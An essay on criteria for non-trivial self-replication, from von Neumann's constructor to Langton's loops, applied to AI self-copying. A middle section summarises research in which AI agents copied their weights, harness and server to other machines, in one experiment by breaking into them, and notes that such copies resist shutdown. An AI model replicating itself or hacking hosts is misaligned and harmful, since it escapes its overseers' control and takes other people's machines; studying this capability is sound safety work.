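# Criteria for non-trivial self-replication and what they imply for AI self-copying

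## What trivial copying is, and why a criterion is needed

Self-replication is when a system makes further working copies of itself. Bacteria and computer viruses both do it. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could. According to Sipper's *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* (1998), he wanted to understand the logic of the process and had no plans to build a device from real molecules. That question led to a literature on artificial replicators. Since 2024 researchers have asked a version of his question about AI systems. They give a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which can also write and run computer commands) access to one machine and test whether it can set up a copy of itself on another.

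It is hard to define what it means for a thing to copy "itself", because many things multiply without anyone calling them reproducers. A crystal in a saturated solution turns the dissolved material around it into more crystal. In 1949 lectures quoted in McMullin's *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, von Neumann said that growing crystals are "self-reproductive by any naive definition", yet nobody is willing to call them self-reproductive. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives the example of red dye, which colours all the water it is put in but is not an organism. *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances*, by the computer scientists Webster and Malcolm, adds fire, photocopied documents and even a pen on a desk, which in a very thin sense reproduces itself from one instant to the next. Similarly,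 a backup program that saves a new copy of a file every night makes 365 copies in a year, though the file does nothing to produce them.

Copying of this kind is trivial because the surroundings, or the laws of the medium, produce the copy, and the thing copied contributes little or nothing. This is easy to see with a pen, but it is much harder to write a criterion that gives the right answer when intuition is unreliable. The reason is clearest in a toy world small enough to work out by hand.

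### Two rules that copy for free

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, such as on and off. At each time step, all the cells update at once, and the same local rule sets each cell's new state from its current state and the states of its neighbours. An "object" is a pattern of states over some patch of the grid, and the rule is the only physics. Von Neumann designed a self-copying machine in such a grid, with 29 states per cell. The setting suits the problem because the physics is completely known, so one can ask exactly how much of the copying the object does and how much the rule does.

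Sometimes the rule does all the copying. Arthur Burks, who completed von Neumann's unfinished book, gave the simplest example in 1970, in a passage that McMullin also quotes. Each cell is either live or off, and a cell becomes live when any of its neighbours is live. On a square grid where each cell has four neighbours, a single live cell becomes five after one step and thirteen after two, and the pattern keeps growing forever. If a single cell may count as an object, each live cell has "reproduced" in the cells next to it, as in the example of dye in water but without the chemistry. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, calls this the infection automaton.

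Burks responded that a self-reproducing automaton must have "some minimal complexity". That seems a good reason to exclude a lone cell, which has no parts or organisation and so hardly any self to reproduce. But complexity alone is not enough, because a second rule, the parity rule, copies complicated patterns just as easily.

In a single row of cells, each cell is either on (1) or off (0). A cell's next state is the sum of its two neighbours' states modulo 2, so whatever its own present state, it will be on if exactly one neighbour is on now, and off otherwise. The row starts with only the cells at positions 0 and 1 on.

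At the first step, cells −1 and 2 each have one live neighbour, so they come on. Cells 0 and 1 also have one live neighbour each, namely one another, so they stay on. The pair has become a smear of four. At the second step, cells 0 and 1 each have two live neighbours and go off. Cells −1 and 2 have one each and stay on, and cells −2 and 3, just beyond the ends of the smear, come on. What remains is one pair at −2 and −1 and another at 2 and 3. The original has gone and two exact copies stand where there was nothing before. Carrying on gives this:

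| Step | Live cells | Separate copies of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | none |
| 2 | −2, −1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 to 4 | none |
| 4 | −4, −3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 5 | −5 to −2, 3 to 6 | none |
| 6 | −6, −5, −2, −1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 4 |

The copying follows from a line of algebra. Let c(i) be the state of cell i. Applying the rule twice gives cell i the value c(i − 2) + 2c(i) + c(i + 2), and modulo 2 the middle term vanishes, so two steps add the cells two places to either side. Likewise, four steps add the cells four places away, and in general 2^k steps add the cells 2^k places away. The row is then the sum of two copies of the starting pattern, one shifted 2^k places left and the other 2^k places right. If the pattern is narrower than the distance between the copies, they do not overlap and nothing cancels.

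This argument holds for any pattern. A sentence encoded in a strip of 1,000 cells will turn into apparent noise and then, at step 512, reappear as two perfect copies with 24 blank cells between them, and a strip of random digits of the same length would be copied just as accurately.

The effect also occurs in two dimensions. Amoroso and Cooper (1971) studied rules of this kind in *Tessellation structures for reproduction of arbitrary patterns*. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, point out that the copying works in one or two dimensions with any prime number p of states, as long as the sums are modulo p. Doubrovinski proves that on a square grid with four neighbours, the number of copies can reach 4, 16, 64 and any higher power of four.

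So the complexity of the thing copied cannot be the criterion. Doubrovinski observes that the parity rule will copy even an incompressible array, one with no description shorter than itself. Whatever threshold is set, some pattern will pass it and still be copied trivially. Burks later specified that "complexity" meant the power to carry out any computation. That requirement concerns what the automaton can do rather than how much detail it contains, and the parity rule does not meet it.

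Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, used a version of the rule that also counts the cell's own state and turns one live cell into five isolated ones. He wrote that the first cell "got reproduced" by the "physics" of the grid and did not reproduce itself.

### Why counting copies is not enough

Another approach is to ignore what the object is like and only count its copies. The computer scientist Edward F. Moore proposed a test of this sort in 1962. As Sayama and Nehaniv state it, a pattern surrounded by blank cells in an infinite grid is self-replicating if, for every number N, the grid at some point holds at least N copies of the pattern.

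The parity rule meets Moore's criterion. The pair of live cells yields two copies at step 2, four at step 6, eight at step 14 and sixteen at step 30. Each of these times is a sum of successive powers of two, and each further power doubles the number of copies. For wider patterns, the sum starts from a larger power. Moore's criterion therefore counts every finite pattern under the parity rule as a self-replicator, so it does not distinguish self-replicators from other patterns there.

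The infection rule fails the criterion because its live cells form one solid mass, so no copy has blank cells around it. Sayama and Nehaniv treat this as a technicality, since single live cells do meet the criterion under many other simple one-dimensional rules. The criterion thus excludes one trivial case because of spacing and admits another that is arguably worse. It is still worth keeping as a minimum, since something that could never give rise to more than a fixed number of copies would be a poor replicator. But it records only the outcome, which is the same whether the object or the physics does the copying.

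The distinction between replication and reproduction does not by itself separate trivial from non-trivial copying. Biologists and computer scientists often use the two words interchangeably, and Sipper noted in 1998 that most people in his field had settled on the less accurate one. In the stricter usage, which Sayama and Nehaniv also adopt, replication yields exact copies, while reproduction allows variation that offspring can inherit. This difference matters a great deal for evolution, but trivial copying can also pass on changes. Under the parity rule, a change to the starting pattern appears in every copy.

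There is no agreed definition of non-trivial self-replication. In October 2025, Cotler and colleagues described its formal characterisation as an open problem. Doubrovinski has since proposed one and proved that it excludes both of the rules above.

### What there is to copy in an AI system

An AI system that can act on a computer has four parts, and copying means something different for each.

The weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model behaves. Copying them means copying a large file, since 27 billion numbers at two bytes each take up 54 gigabytes. The copier also needs to be able to read the file, which may not be possible when a company keeps the weights on its own servers and only lets users send questions. The harness is a small folder of code and text that gives the model instructions, memory and the ability to run commands. Without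 it, the weights can't do anything on a computer.

The model also needs a program to run it, usually called an inference server, which loads the weights into memory and answers requests. A parent system need not pass this program to its copy. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) gives the steps for getting a copy running: transfer the project folder, install the software packages named in a list, check that the weights are complete, and start the server. The installer normally downloads those packages from a public archive, so the parent only has to supply the list.

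The fourth part is hardware, which the system doesn't copy. The new system runs on a computer that somebody else built. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an experiment by the American group Palisade Research, the AI agent got its second computer by breaking into it. Palisade Research reports that one of the models, with 27 billion weights, needed only a single A100, a processor common in data centres. The experimenters scored the attempts in stages, from finding the model's files to copying the weights across to getting an answer from the new model. The last stage matters because a file of weights on a disk does nothing until a computer runs it. From here on, a replica means a running copy with its own weights, harness and computer.

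On this breakdown, an AI system seems to contribute rather little to its own copying, since it copies two of the four parts, downloads one and moves into the last. But organisms rely on their surroundings too, and whether they count as self-replicators depends on where one draws the boundary. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor's classification, in which DNA is an assisted reproducer because it needs many enzymes to unwind and copy it. The whole cell, which includes those enzymes, reproduces unaided, given energy and raw materials. A file of weights needs at least as much help as DNA. Weights, harness and server running together might be comparable to the cell, if the system itself issues the copying commands and they don't come from someone else's script.

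The end result doesn't show how a model was copied. Two computers end up running the same model whether a backup program made the second copy, an engineer typed the installation commands, or the model worked out how to copy itself. A company with a popular model runs many copies at once, and the company's scheduling software starts and stops them. Such a model is complex enough to pass a complexity threshold, and it has enough copies to meet any realistic minimum. A large enough pattern copied under the parity rule would also pass both tests, so they don't rule out trivial copying.

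A criterion for self-replication must say how much a system has to contribute to its own copying. It can't require the system to do everything, since no known replicator does; Langton asked only that responsibility lie "primarily" with the parent, and left room for help from physics. But if it required nothing, the pen on the desk would qualify. Where the line falls between these extremes decides which AI behaviours are worth testing. A test that counts copies will flag every routine deployment, while one that requires a system to build its own hardware will flag no AI at all, not even one that is spreading across other people's machines. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports researchers' concern that attacks of this last kind would be far harder to stop, since switching off a single machine achieves little once copies are running on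 others. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a September 2025 paper which argues instead that the ability to make a copy does not make a system dangerous, and that its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more. The two positions are closer than they look, because a copy that a system made by its own efforts is evidence of its autonomy and access, which a copy made by a backup program is not.

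## Universal construction as the criterion

The strictest criterion for how much a replicator must contribute requires it to be able to build anything. The idea grew out of a puzzle about blueprints.

A machine that builds another machine needs a plan of the product and rules for carrying out the plan. It therefore seems that the builder must be more complicated than the product, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. Living things don't fit this pattern, since bacteria produce bacteria, and organisms have become more complicated over time. Von Neumann remarked in his 1949 lectures, printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), that either view can seem obvious, although they contradict each other.

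The difficulty is clearer in a grid of cells, where the sizes of the machine and its plan can be counted. The simplest complete plan lists the state of every cell in the rectangle that the machine occupies. For a rectangle of n cells, von Neumann's list has n + 6 numbers (the extra six give the rectangle's size and position), with commas between them and a period at the end, so it takes up at least 2n + 12 cells. A machine of 10,000 cells needs a plan of at least 20,012. If the machine carries the plan, and the plan must describe everything the machine carries, there are at least 30,012 cells to describe. That takes at least 60,036 cells, which also need describing, and so on. The plan is always more than twice as big as the machine that is supposed to contain it. Other notations are possible, but von Neumann knew of none that removed the difficulty directly.

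### The machine and its tape

His indirect solution uses three devices. Write d(X) for the description of a machine X, in the form of a tape.

- A is the constructor. Given d(X), it builds X from the parts available.
- B is the copier. Given any tape, it makes another one like it.
- C is the control. It switches A and B on in turn, attaches the new tape to the new machine and releases the pair.

The three together form a machine, D. Given d(X), for any machine X that the notation can describe, D produces X with d(X) attached. D is itself a machine made of the same parts, so it has a description, d(D). Given a tape carrying d(D), D produces another D with d(D) attached, which is a copy of the machine and tape that were there at the start.

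In the 1949 version, A and B use up the tapes they read, so the number of copies matters. Suppose D starts with one copy of d(D). If B turns it into two, A uses up one to build the new machine and the new machine gets the other. The parent is left without a tape and can't reproduce again. If B makes three copies, the parent keeps one, and both machines are complete. In the later grid version, reading leaves the tape intact, so a single new copy is enough.

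The argument avoids circularity, even though C has to handle a description that includes C, because von Neumann specified A, B and C without reference to any particular X and could then choose D as the X. It also avoids an infinite regress, because d(D) describes D but not the tape attached to D. B copies the tape for the new machine, and it can copy a tape of any length despite its own fixed size. Von Neumann called this copying the decisive step.

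So the machine uses the description twice. A reads it as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it. The difference is easy to see in the first working implementation, which Umberto Pesavento built with R. Nobili in 1994. Pesavento (1995) explains in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that the machine scans a tape of 0s and 1s several times. On the copying pass it takes the digits one by one, writing a 1 for each 1 and leaving a blank for each 0. On the building pass it takes them in groups of five. The group 11001 moves the writing arm one cell to the right, 10101 moves it up, and most other groups specify what to put in a cell. Only the group 11011, which marks the boundary between phases, counts as a signal on both passes.

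*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) compares reading the tape to the way a cell's ribosomes translate genes into proteins, and copying the tape to the way its enzymes duplicate DNA regardless of what it codes for. Von Neumann devised the scheme before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, although biologists already had evidence that DNA carried heredity.

Neither A nor B can reproduce itself alone. If A gets d(A), it builds a second A, but the second A has no tape, so it can build nothing. If B gets d(B), it copies the tape, which leaves two tapes but only one B. C can neither build nor copy. Von Neumann pointed out that the parts of a self-reproducing system can all be necessary without any of them being self-reproducing, so it would be a mistake to look for a single component that does the reproducing.

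Von Neumann gave the machine a tape to copy because he saw a practical problem with having it inspect and copy itself. To find out what state a cell is in, a copier has to send a pulse into it and watch the response. A tape stays passive when probed, but a working machine may react, so the copier would be copying something that its own measurements had altered. He also suspected that a general method for copying machines directly would run into logical paradoxes. Self-inspection is possible in simpler cases, though. Cotler and colleagues mention small looped patterns, designed by Ibáñez and others, that replicate this way.

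### Twenty-nine states

Von Neumann first imagined D floating on a lake of spare parts such as girders, switches and welding tools. He moved to a grid of cells after the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested it. Burks (1969) outlines the grid in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, a report that became his 1970 essay. Each cell has four neighbours.

One of the 29 states is blank. Sixteen are wire states, which differ in which of four directions the wire points, which of two kinds it is, and whether it is carrying a pulse. Four are junctions, which combine incoming pulses, delay them and send them along several branches. The other eight are brief intermediate states that a blank cell goes through while arriving pulses determine what it will become.

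The machine builds in this grid by extending a constructing arm, made of wire cells, into a blank area and sending pulses along it. Some pulses turn the blank cell at the arm's tip into a wire or a junction, and others can turn a cell blank again. The arm fills in cells as it retreats so that it doesn't disturb what it has already built. A last pulse then starts the new machine. Cotler and colleagues cite an estimate of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for the whole self-replicator.

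The constructor is "universal" only in the sense that it can build any machine that stays quiet, with no pulses moving in it, until the final pulse starts it. It can't build some patterns, such as Burks's example of a cell in one of the intermediate states surrounded by quiet junctions. One can place that pattern on the grid at the first moment, but nothing that happens in the grid will ever produce it. Freitas and Merkle quote a remark that what counts as universal construction depends on the setting, whereas universal computation has a fixed meaning. One therefore has to check that a so-called universal constructor belongs to the class of machines it can build. Von Neumann's does, because it too is quiet before it starts.

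### The case for demanding universality

Burks saw that von Neumann's theorem would mean little if a single live cell under the infection rule also satisfied it, so he wanted to state the result "in such a way that it cannot be trivialized". He demanded a minimal complexity, which could be defined in several ways, and chose to require that the self-reproducing machine also be a Turing machine, a finite control unit that reads and writes on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation, given the right program.

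This requirement goes beyond universal construction because, as Pesavento notes, a universal constructor need not contain a universal computer. Burks met it by joining a universal computer to the constructor and putting the description of the combined machine on its own tape.

There is a good argument for a criterion this strict. The parity rule copies every pattern, and no pattern can make it do anything else. A universal constructor, by contrast, copies itself only because of what is on its tape. With a different tape, the same machine in the same grid will build a timer or an adding circuit. So the grid has no special tendency to multiply this particular pattern, and the copying is due mainly to the machine and its tape.

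Universality also sets a definite threshold, since one can prove that a machine has it. Von Neumann thought there was a threshold below which machines could only make things simpler than themselves and above which they could make their equals or better. This interested him because evolution would need machines above the threshold. He guessed that it lay in the millions of parts for the floating parts he had in mind. A universal constructor is above the threshold by definition, since it can build its own equal.

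### A single cell that passes

The requirement did not exclude trivial self-reproduction, although Burks wanted it to. In *On Universal Computer-Constructors* (1973), the computer scientist Gabor Herman described a cellular automaton in which a single cell is a universal computer and also reproduces trivially. He concluded that theorists needed new mathematical conditions to guarantee non-trivial self-reproduction.

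One cell could compute anything computable because a Turing machine keeps its program and data on the tape, so the control unit can be very small. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described a universal machine with seven control states and four tape symbols.

To put such a machine on a grid, we can have each cell hold one of the four symbols, together with either a control state or a mark meaning "no control unit here". Each row is then a tape, and the one cell in the row that holds a control state is the machine's control unit. We then add an eighth control state, called "start". A cell in the start state puts the cell directly above it into the start state, and at the next step it begins computing along its own row. After 100 steps, 101 rows each contain a universal computer, all descended from one cell. The grid needs 9 × 4 = 36 states per cell, not many more than von Neumann's 29.

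The cell passes Burks's test because it reproduces and is a universal computer, but these two properties are unrelated. The rule copies the cell before any computing has begun, just as the infection rule copies a live cell. Requiring universal construction instead has the same problem. One can enlarge the control unit so that it can write any state into any cell it visits, following a description on the tape, and the rule will copy that cell just as easily.

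A defender of the criterion could reply that such examples make self-replication too easy by building too much into each cell. Von Neumann warned that choosing elementary parts as capable as whole organisms removes the problem by definition. But he also said that the choice of parts depends on common sense rather than a rigorous rule, and it is hard to see a common-sense reason to accept cells with 29 states but reject cells with 36.

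The Python interpreter is a universal computer, given enough memory. If a backup program copies it to another disk every night, a universal computer has multiplied without contributing to the copying. An AI agent that can write and run code would also meet the criterion, even if an engineer made all the copies.

These examples lack a connection between the general ability and the copying. Von Neumann's machine copies itself using the same ability that would let it build other things. Requiring this connection could repair the criterion, and I think any defensible version has to require it.

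But the connection itself then excludes the trivial cases, so there is no longer an obvious reason to require the ability to be universal.

### Universal computation without self-replication

Herman's cell is universal, but its copying does not depend on its universality. Cotler and colleagues have since shown that a grid can support universal computation without allowing any self-replicators. It had been natural to assume that universal computation guaranteed self-replicators. For example, people believed that the Game of Life, an automaton with two states per cell, contained self-replicators before anyone had proved it, because they knew that it could support universal computation.

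The counterexample is a single row of cells. Each cell holds a tape symbol and may also hold a control unit, called a head. A lone head on a fresh row runs as a universal Turing machine, so the row is universal. The special rules matter only when there are several heads. Whenever a head leaves a cell, it marks the cell with an arrow showing which way it went. A head that has moved right and then turns back finds its own arrows pointing right and carries on. If it is moving left and the next cell has an arrow pointing left, the arrow isn't its own, and it halts. Heads also halt when they end up next to each other.

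These rules confine each head to the stretch between its two neighbours' starting positions and prevent it from passing information to either neighbour. Only heads act in this grid, and a head can neither make another head nor recruit an existing one. A finite group of heads therefore can never become a growing population of working copies.

Self-replication has no accepted definition, which makes it hard to prove that a grid has no self-replicators. Cotler and colleagues therefore use a condition so weak that, they argue, any future definition would have to include it. Under this condition, some bounded pattern must go through at least two different states, and the number of copies of this changing pattern must grow without limit. The starting grid must also be simple enough that the copies aren't already stored in it.

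This condition admits trivial cases, such as the pair of live cells under the parity rule. Seen through a window four cells wide, the pair is off-on-on-off, and one step later all four cells are on. This two-step sequence begins in two separate windows at step 2, in four at step 6 and in eight at step 14. But the condition's weakness makes the negative result stronger, because a grid that fails it can't support even this kind of copying, let alone von Neumann's machine.

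Cotler and colleagues argue that a quine, a program that prints its own source code, copies a description but not the machine that runs it. This is their reply to the objection that every universal programming language has quines. In their grid, a head can copy stretches of tape, but the copies have no head to read them. They make a similar point about Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulated world in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. The virtual machine that runs the programs does most of the construction, so the programs mainly copy descriptions.

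A stronger kind of universality does guarantee self-replication. Cotler and colleagues call a grid locally universal if a universal Turing machine can run in some bounded region of it, which may grow as the machine needs more tape. A grid is globally universal if it can imitate every other grid of the same or lower dimension, using blocks of its own cells to represent the other grid's cells. A globally universal grid can imitate one that contains a self-replicator, so it contains a self-replicator too.

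Self-replication doesn't require global universality, though. Some reversible automata, whose history can always be run backwards, support universal self-replicators. Yet they can't simulate a rule that erases everything, because erasing destroys the information needed to run backwards. Universal self-replicators are conjectured to exist in Rule 110, a locally universal, one-dimensional rule with two states, but nobody has proved it.

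This ordering depends partly on stipulation. Cotler and colleagues describe the class of grids with universal self-replicators only informally, and they assume that any future definition would include von Neumann's grid and any grid that can globally imitate one already in the class. They note that von Neumann built a non-trivial self-replicator without formally defining what made it non-trivial. They also leave open whether there is a series of increasingly strict conditions, from virus-like copying to something like cell division.

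### What universality secures

Universal construction guarantees that self-reproduction is possible. A machine that can copy its tape and build anything in a class that includes itself can reproduce if its tape describes the machine. Universal computation does not guarantee this. A grid can support universal computation but no self-replicators, and a machine can be a universal computer even if its surroundings do all the copying.

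Universal construction isn't necessary either. Langton objected that the requirement excludes every natural reproducer along with the trivial cases, since nobody has shown that any organism is a universal constructor. A bacterium makes more bacteria from the materials around it, but it can't build an arbitrary machine from them. Langton therefore dropped universality and kept the two uses of the description as his test. Rocha points out that a description can specify only the parts its language refers to, and genes specify chains of amino acids. The first self-replicating molecules were presumably far more limited. Freitas and Merkle quote a remark that universality is "absurdly overkill" for anyone who only wants self-replication.

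## Self-directed copying as the criterion

Von Neumann asked what kind of organisation is sufficient for a machine to reproduce itself, and in 1984 Langton asked what kind is necessary. Universal construction is sufficient but not necessary, because a machine that can build only copies of itself still replicates.

If universality is not required, some other condition has to exclude the patterns that the parity rule copies. Langton required the copying to be "actively directed by the configuration itself". The grid's rule may help, but it must not copy the structure while the structure does nothing.

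"Actively directed" is vague, so Langton added a more definite requirement, the double use of the description in von Neumann's machine. He called carrying out the description "translation" and copying it unread "transcription". (Biologists use "transcription" more narrowly, for the copying of DNA into RNA.)

A pattern under the parity rule fails this test, since none of its cells works as an instruction. Herman's single-cell computer fails too, because its tape plays no part in the copying.

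### How the loop copies itself

Langton found his example among the parts of a universal constructor that Edgar Codd had designed in the 1960s with only 8 states per cell. Codd used closed loops of wire as clocks. A signal going round the loop passes a junction at regular intervals, and each time a copy of it leaves along a side branch. Langton saw that such a loop could also store a program. Because the signals keep circulating, the loop needs no tape or machinery to move a reading head along it.

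The wire has a core of cells in state 1, with a sheath of cells in state 2 on either side. A signal is a pair of cells in the core. The front cell is in state 4, 5, 6 or 7, and the cell behind it is in state 0, which fixes the direction of travel. The pair moves one cell per step, and at a junction a copy continues along each branch.

The difficulty is fitting the instructions for a loop into a loop of the same size. In Codd's grid, the signals that lengthen a wire by one cell take up six cells. Langton made the loop square, so that the program only has to describe one side and one corner and can then run four times. The program was still too long, so he changed the grid's rule to let a single 7 signal lengthen the wire by one cell and two 4 signals in succession turn it left. The whole program is six 7s followed by two 4s. Each signal takes up two cells and is followed by a one-cell gap,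 so the program fills 24 of the 28 core cells in the ring.

The loop starts with a short arm at its lower right corner, and copying goes as follows:

1. Each signal that reaches the junction between the ring and the arm splits in two. One copy stays in the ring and the other travels down the arm.
2. At the tip of the arm, the six 7s lengthen it by six cells and the two 4s turn it left. Each further pass of the program adds another side and corner.
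3. By step 124 the tip has run into the side of the arm and fused with it, which closes a second ring. The signals already in that part of the arm go on circulating there, so the daughter has the program too.
4. Signals collide at the new junction and produce a 5 and a 6. The 5 travels back to the parent, and the connecting piece of wire retracts behind it. It then moves through the sheath to the parent's next corner and starts a new arm there. The 6 breaks through the daughter's sheath at a corner and starts the daughter's first arm, while a new 7 fills the gap in the daughter's program.

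After 151 steps, one loop has become two identical loops. Each fits in a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells and has 86 cells in nonzero states, compared with tens of thousands for the universal constructors. The daughter builds its own daughter to the right, and the parent builds its next one above. When an arm meets another loop, it retracts, and a sheath cell blocks the core and erases the signals as they arrive. The colony therefore grows like a coral reef, with active loops at the edge and empty ones inside.

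The loop transcribes its description at the junction, where a signal splits without affecting what the loop builds, and translates it at the tip, where the signal changes the wire.

### Down to five cells

In 1988 R. C. Newman used Langton's loop to estimate the probability that life arose by chance, assuming that nothing much simpler could replicate. Byl (1989), in *Self-Reproduction in Small Cellular Automata*, showed that much simpler loops could. He used one signal instead of two for a left turn, removed the inner wall of the sheath, and combined the functions of states 5 and 6 in one state. The resulting 12-cell loop has 6 states per cell and copies itself in 25 steps. Byl said it met all of Langton's criteria.

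Reggia, Armentrout and colleagues, in *Simple Systems Exhibiting Self-Directed Replication*, then removed the outer wall as well. They found that a growing wire can distinguish left from right with just a small cap of cells, which forms at the tip of the arm and moves forward with it. Codd had thought the wire needed a sheath for this. Their version of Langton's loop runs the same program with 32 cells. Their smallest loop has five cells, a two-by-two block with one more cell sticking out as the arm. Two cells of the block hold signals, one for lengthening the arm and one for turning it. Freitas and Merkle mention a 2001 demonstration of this loop with chess pieces on a chessboard.

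The table below adds rule counts from *Cellular Automata Models of Self-Replicating Systems* (Reggia, Chou and Lohn, 1998). A "rule" here gives a cell's next state for one combination of its own state and its neighbours' states. The counts include only rules that help to make one copy and that change a cell's state. The last column gives the count divided by the number of cells in the loop.

| Loop | Cells | States | Steps per copy | Rules | Rules per cell |
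|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with full sheath | 86 | 8 | 151 | 101 | 1.2 |
| Same program, no sheath | 32 | 8 | 150 | 104 | 3.3 |
| Outer wall only | 12 | 6 | 25 | 60 | 5.0 |
| Six cells, no sheath | 6 | 8 | 14 | 49 | 8.2 |
| Five cells, no sheath | 5 | 6 | 17 | 35 | 7.0 |

### Whether the rule does the work

From the largest loop to the smallest, the number of cells falls by a factor of 17, but the number of rules falls by a factor of less than three. So as the loops get smaller, the copying depends more on the rule table and less on the loop.

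Some of the simplification only moved work from the structure to the rule, as Langton had already done. In Codd's constructor, circuits made of cells decode the tape and generate the signals. Langton removed those circuits and rewrote the rule so that each signal was more powerful, though the set as a whole was less general.

Byl's smallest loops show the trade-off between loop size and number of rules most clearly. Byl counts 57 rules for the 12-cell loop, using default entries to shorten the list. Two more rules allow an 11-cell loop to replicate, and another four allow a 10-cell loop to make two copies before it becomes sterile.

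Reggia and colleagues chose a starting pattern and then wrote rules that would make it replicate, a task they call "straightforward but tedious". They also report that a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection, can find such rules automatically for arbitrarily chosen simple structures. If a designer can write a rule that makes almost any small pattern multiply, it is hard to credit the pattern with the copying.

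Perrier, Sipper and Zahnd (1996), in *Toward a viable, self-reproducing universal computer*, raise a more general form of the objection. They consider the line between trivial and non-trivial copying "far from settled" because everything that happens in a cellular automaton results from its rule. This form of the objection is too broad. It would also apply to von Neumann's machine, which does only what its grid's rule produces, and to a bacterium, which does only what chemistry produces, though nobody concludes that the bacterium contributes nothing to its own copying.

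The objection is stronger against the smallest loops. Sayama and Nehaniv find it hard to call these loops non-trivial when comparing them with crystals or spreading activation. They suggest that the loops' complexity is "in the eyes of the observer" who knows how researchers arrived at them. Someone who came across the five-cell loop without knowing about its 86-cell ancestor would just see a small blob in a grid where such blobs multiply.

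Langton's two uses of the description don't settle the matter, because one could try to find them in the infection rule too. A live cell's state has the effect of an instruction ("turn on") and is also copied. A defender can point out that these are separate events in separate places in Langton's loop, though the two places are almost next to each other in the five-cell loop, whose arm starts out one cell long. Langton did hold that a single cell could never be said to reproduce itself, but he gave no minimum size above that.

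The rule can also complete an unfinished structure. Byl reports an 11-cell pattern that grows to 12 cells and then replicates normally, and an 8-cell pattern that produces one 11-cell daughter, which can then copy itself. It is hard to say at what point such a pattern stops directing the construction and merely triggers it.

### Replication as a matter of degree

One can accept all this and still defend the criterion, because self-replication need not begin at an exact point, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. Langton imagined a continuous scale of self-reproducing things, from the simple copying processes that the chemistry of the early Earth must have supported to living cells and universal constructors. He put his loop somewhere in the middle. The five-cell loop is closer to the simple end.

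*A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (Adams and Lipson, 2009) also treats self-replication as a matter of degree, and as a property of a system together with its surroundings. Snowshoe hares, for example, replicate well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert and even worse in deep space. Adams and Lipson point out that at a lower level, cells also just let physics run its course. This counts against calling a program trivial because it gets the operating system to do its copying, or a virus trivial because it carries instructions but no machinery to follow them.

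This is a good answer to the general objection, but it doesn't show how to place a system on the scale. Adams and Lipson's own measure compares the number of later copies when the system is present at the start with the number when it is absent. They deliberately leave out whether the system or its environment did the copying. They therefore worry about a factory that duplicates anything put into it, and can only hope that such trivial cases will score low.

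Counting rules per cell is a crude alternative because the count depends on how the rules are written. Byl shortened Langton's list from 219 entries to 108 just by using defaults. Doubrovinski proposed a formal measure of how much the structure itself contributes, arguing that a criterion that ignores the rule attributes the rule's information to the object.

Even without a measure, one reason to credit Langton's loop with directing its own copying is that what a loop of this kind builds depends on its program. In Codd's grid, a loop that contains only the signals for lengthening a wire will extend its arm forever and never make another loop. The five-cell loop's program has only two signals, so there is very little to vary, and this is a better reason than the loop's size to doubt that it directs its own copying.

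### The test and its gaps

A system meets the criterion if it carries a description, follows that description to make the copy, duplicates the description in the copy without interpreting it, and does most of this itself.

A photocopied page fails this criterion because nothing follows the marks on it as instructions for copying. A program in a nightly backup also fails, since the backup would copy it even if nobody ever ran it. A computer virus meets the criterion because the computer runs its code as instructions, and that code copies itself into other files as data. An AI agent that copies its own weights also uses them as both instructions and data, because running them produces the copying commands, and those commands treat the weights as an ordinary file.

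However, the virus and the agent both depend on an operating system, and the criterion doesn't settle whether they do "most" of the work, because that depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Cotler and colleagues hold that Tierra's virtual machine does most of the construction there. They accept Langton's loops as non-trivial because the constructor is part of the loop's own layout and the grid's rule is comparatively simple and general, although a rule written specially for a five-cell loop is not very general either.

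The test also excludes things that arguably belong. Sayama and Nehaniv point out that it misses machines that reproduce by inspecting themselves, without a separate description. They suggest that the self-copying RNA strands that some theories place at the origin of life worked in a similar way, with the whole strand serving as a template. Langton gave up universal construction partly because he didn't want to exclude the earliest self-replicating molecules, but his own criterion also excludes them if they were only templates.

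The criterion also does not require that a changed description can produce a changed but working daughter. Sayama and Nehaniv note that Langton's loop meets his criterion without this ability, though a later version of the loop has it.

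## Heritable variation as the criterion

Langton's criterion does not require a machine to be able to pass on a change and still work, and some readers of von Neumann think this ability was the point of his whole project. In their view, he wanted to know how machines could make machines more complicated than themselves, as organisms have done through evolution. They think he never found copying itself puzzling, since crystals can do it.

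*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* records that, in his 1949 lectures, von Neumann suggested a way to exclude crystals: a thing should count as self-reproducing only if its offspring can inherit mutations, not merely because it makes more of its kind. He also explained that by "complication" he meant the difficulty of what an object can do, not how intricate the object is. Rocha concludes that von Neumann was looking for the logical requirements for matter that can evolve. McMullin takes a similar view and calls the confusion over von Neumann's aims the "von Neumann Myth".

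Sayama and Nehaniv divide the problem into two parts: how a mechanism can produce something at least as complex as itself, and how complexity can increase over many generations. Von Neumann's machine with its tape solves the first part. He had a solution to the second part in principle but no detailed design.

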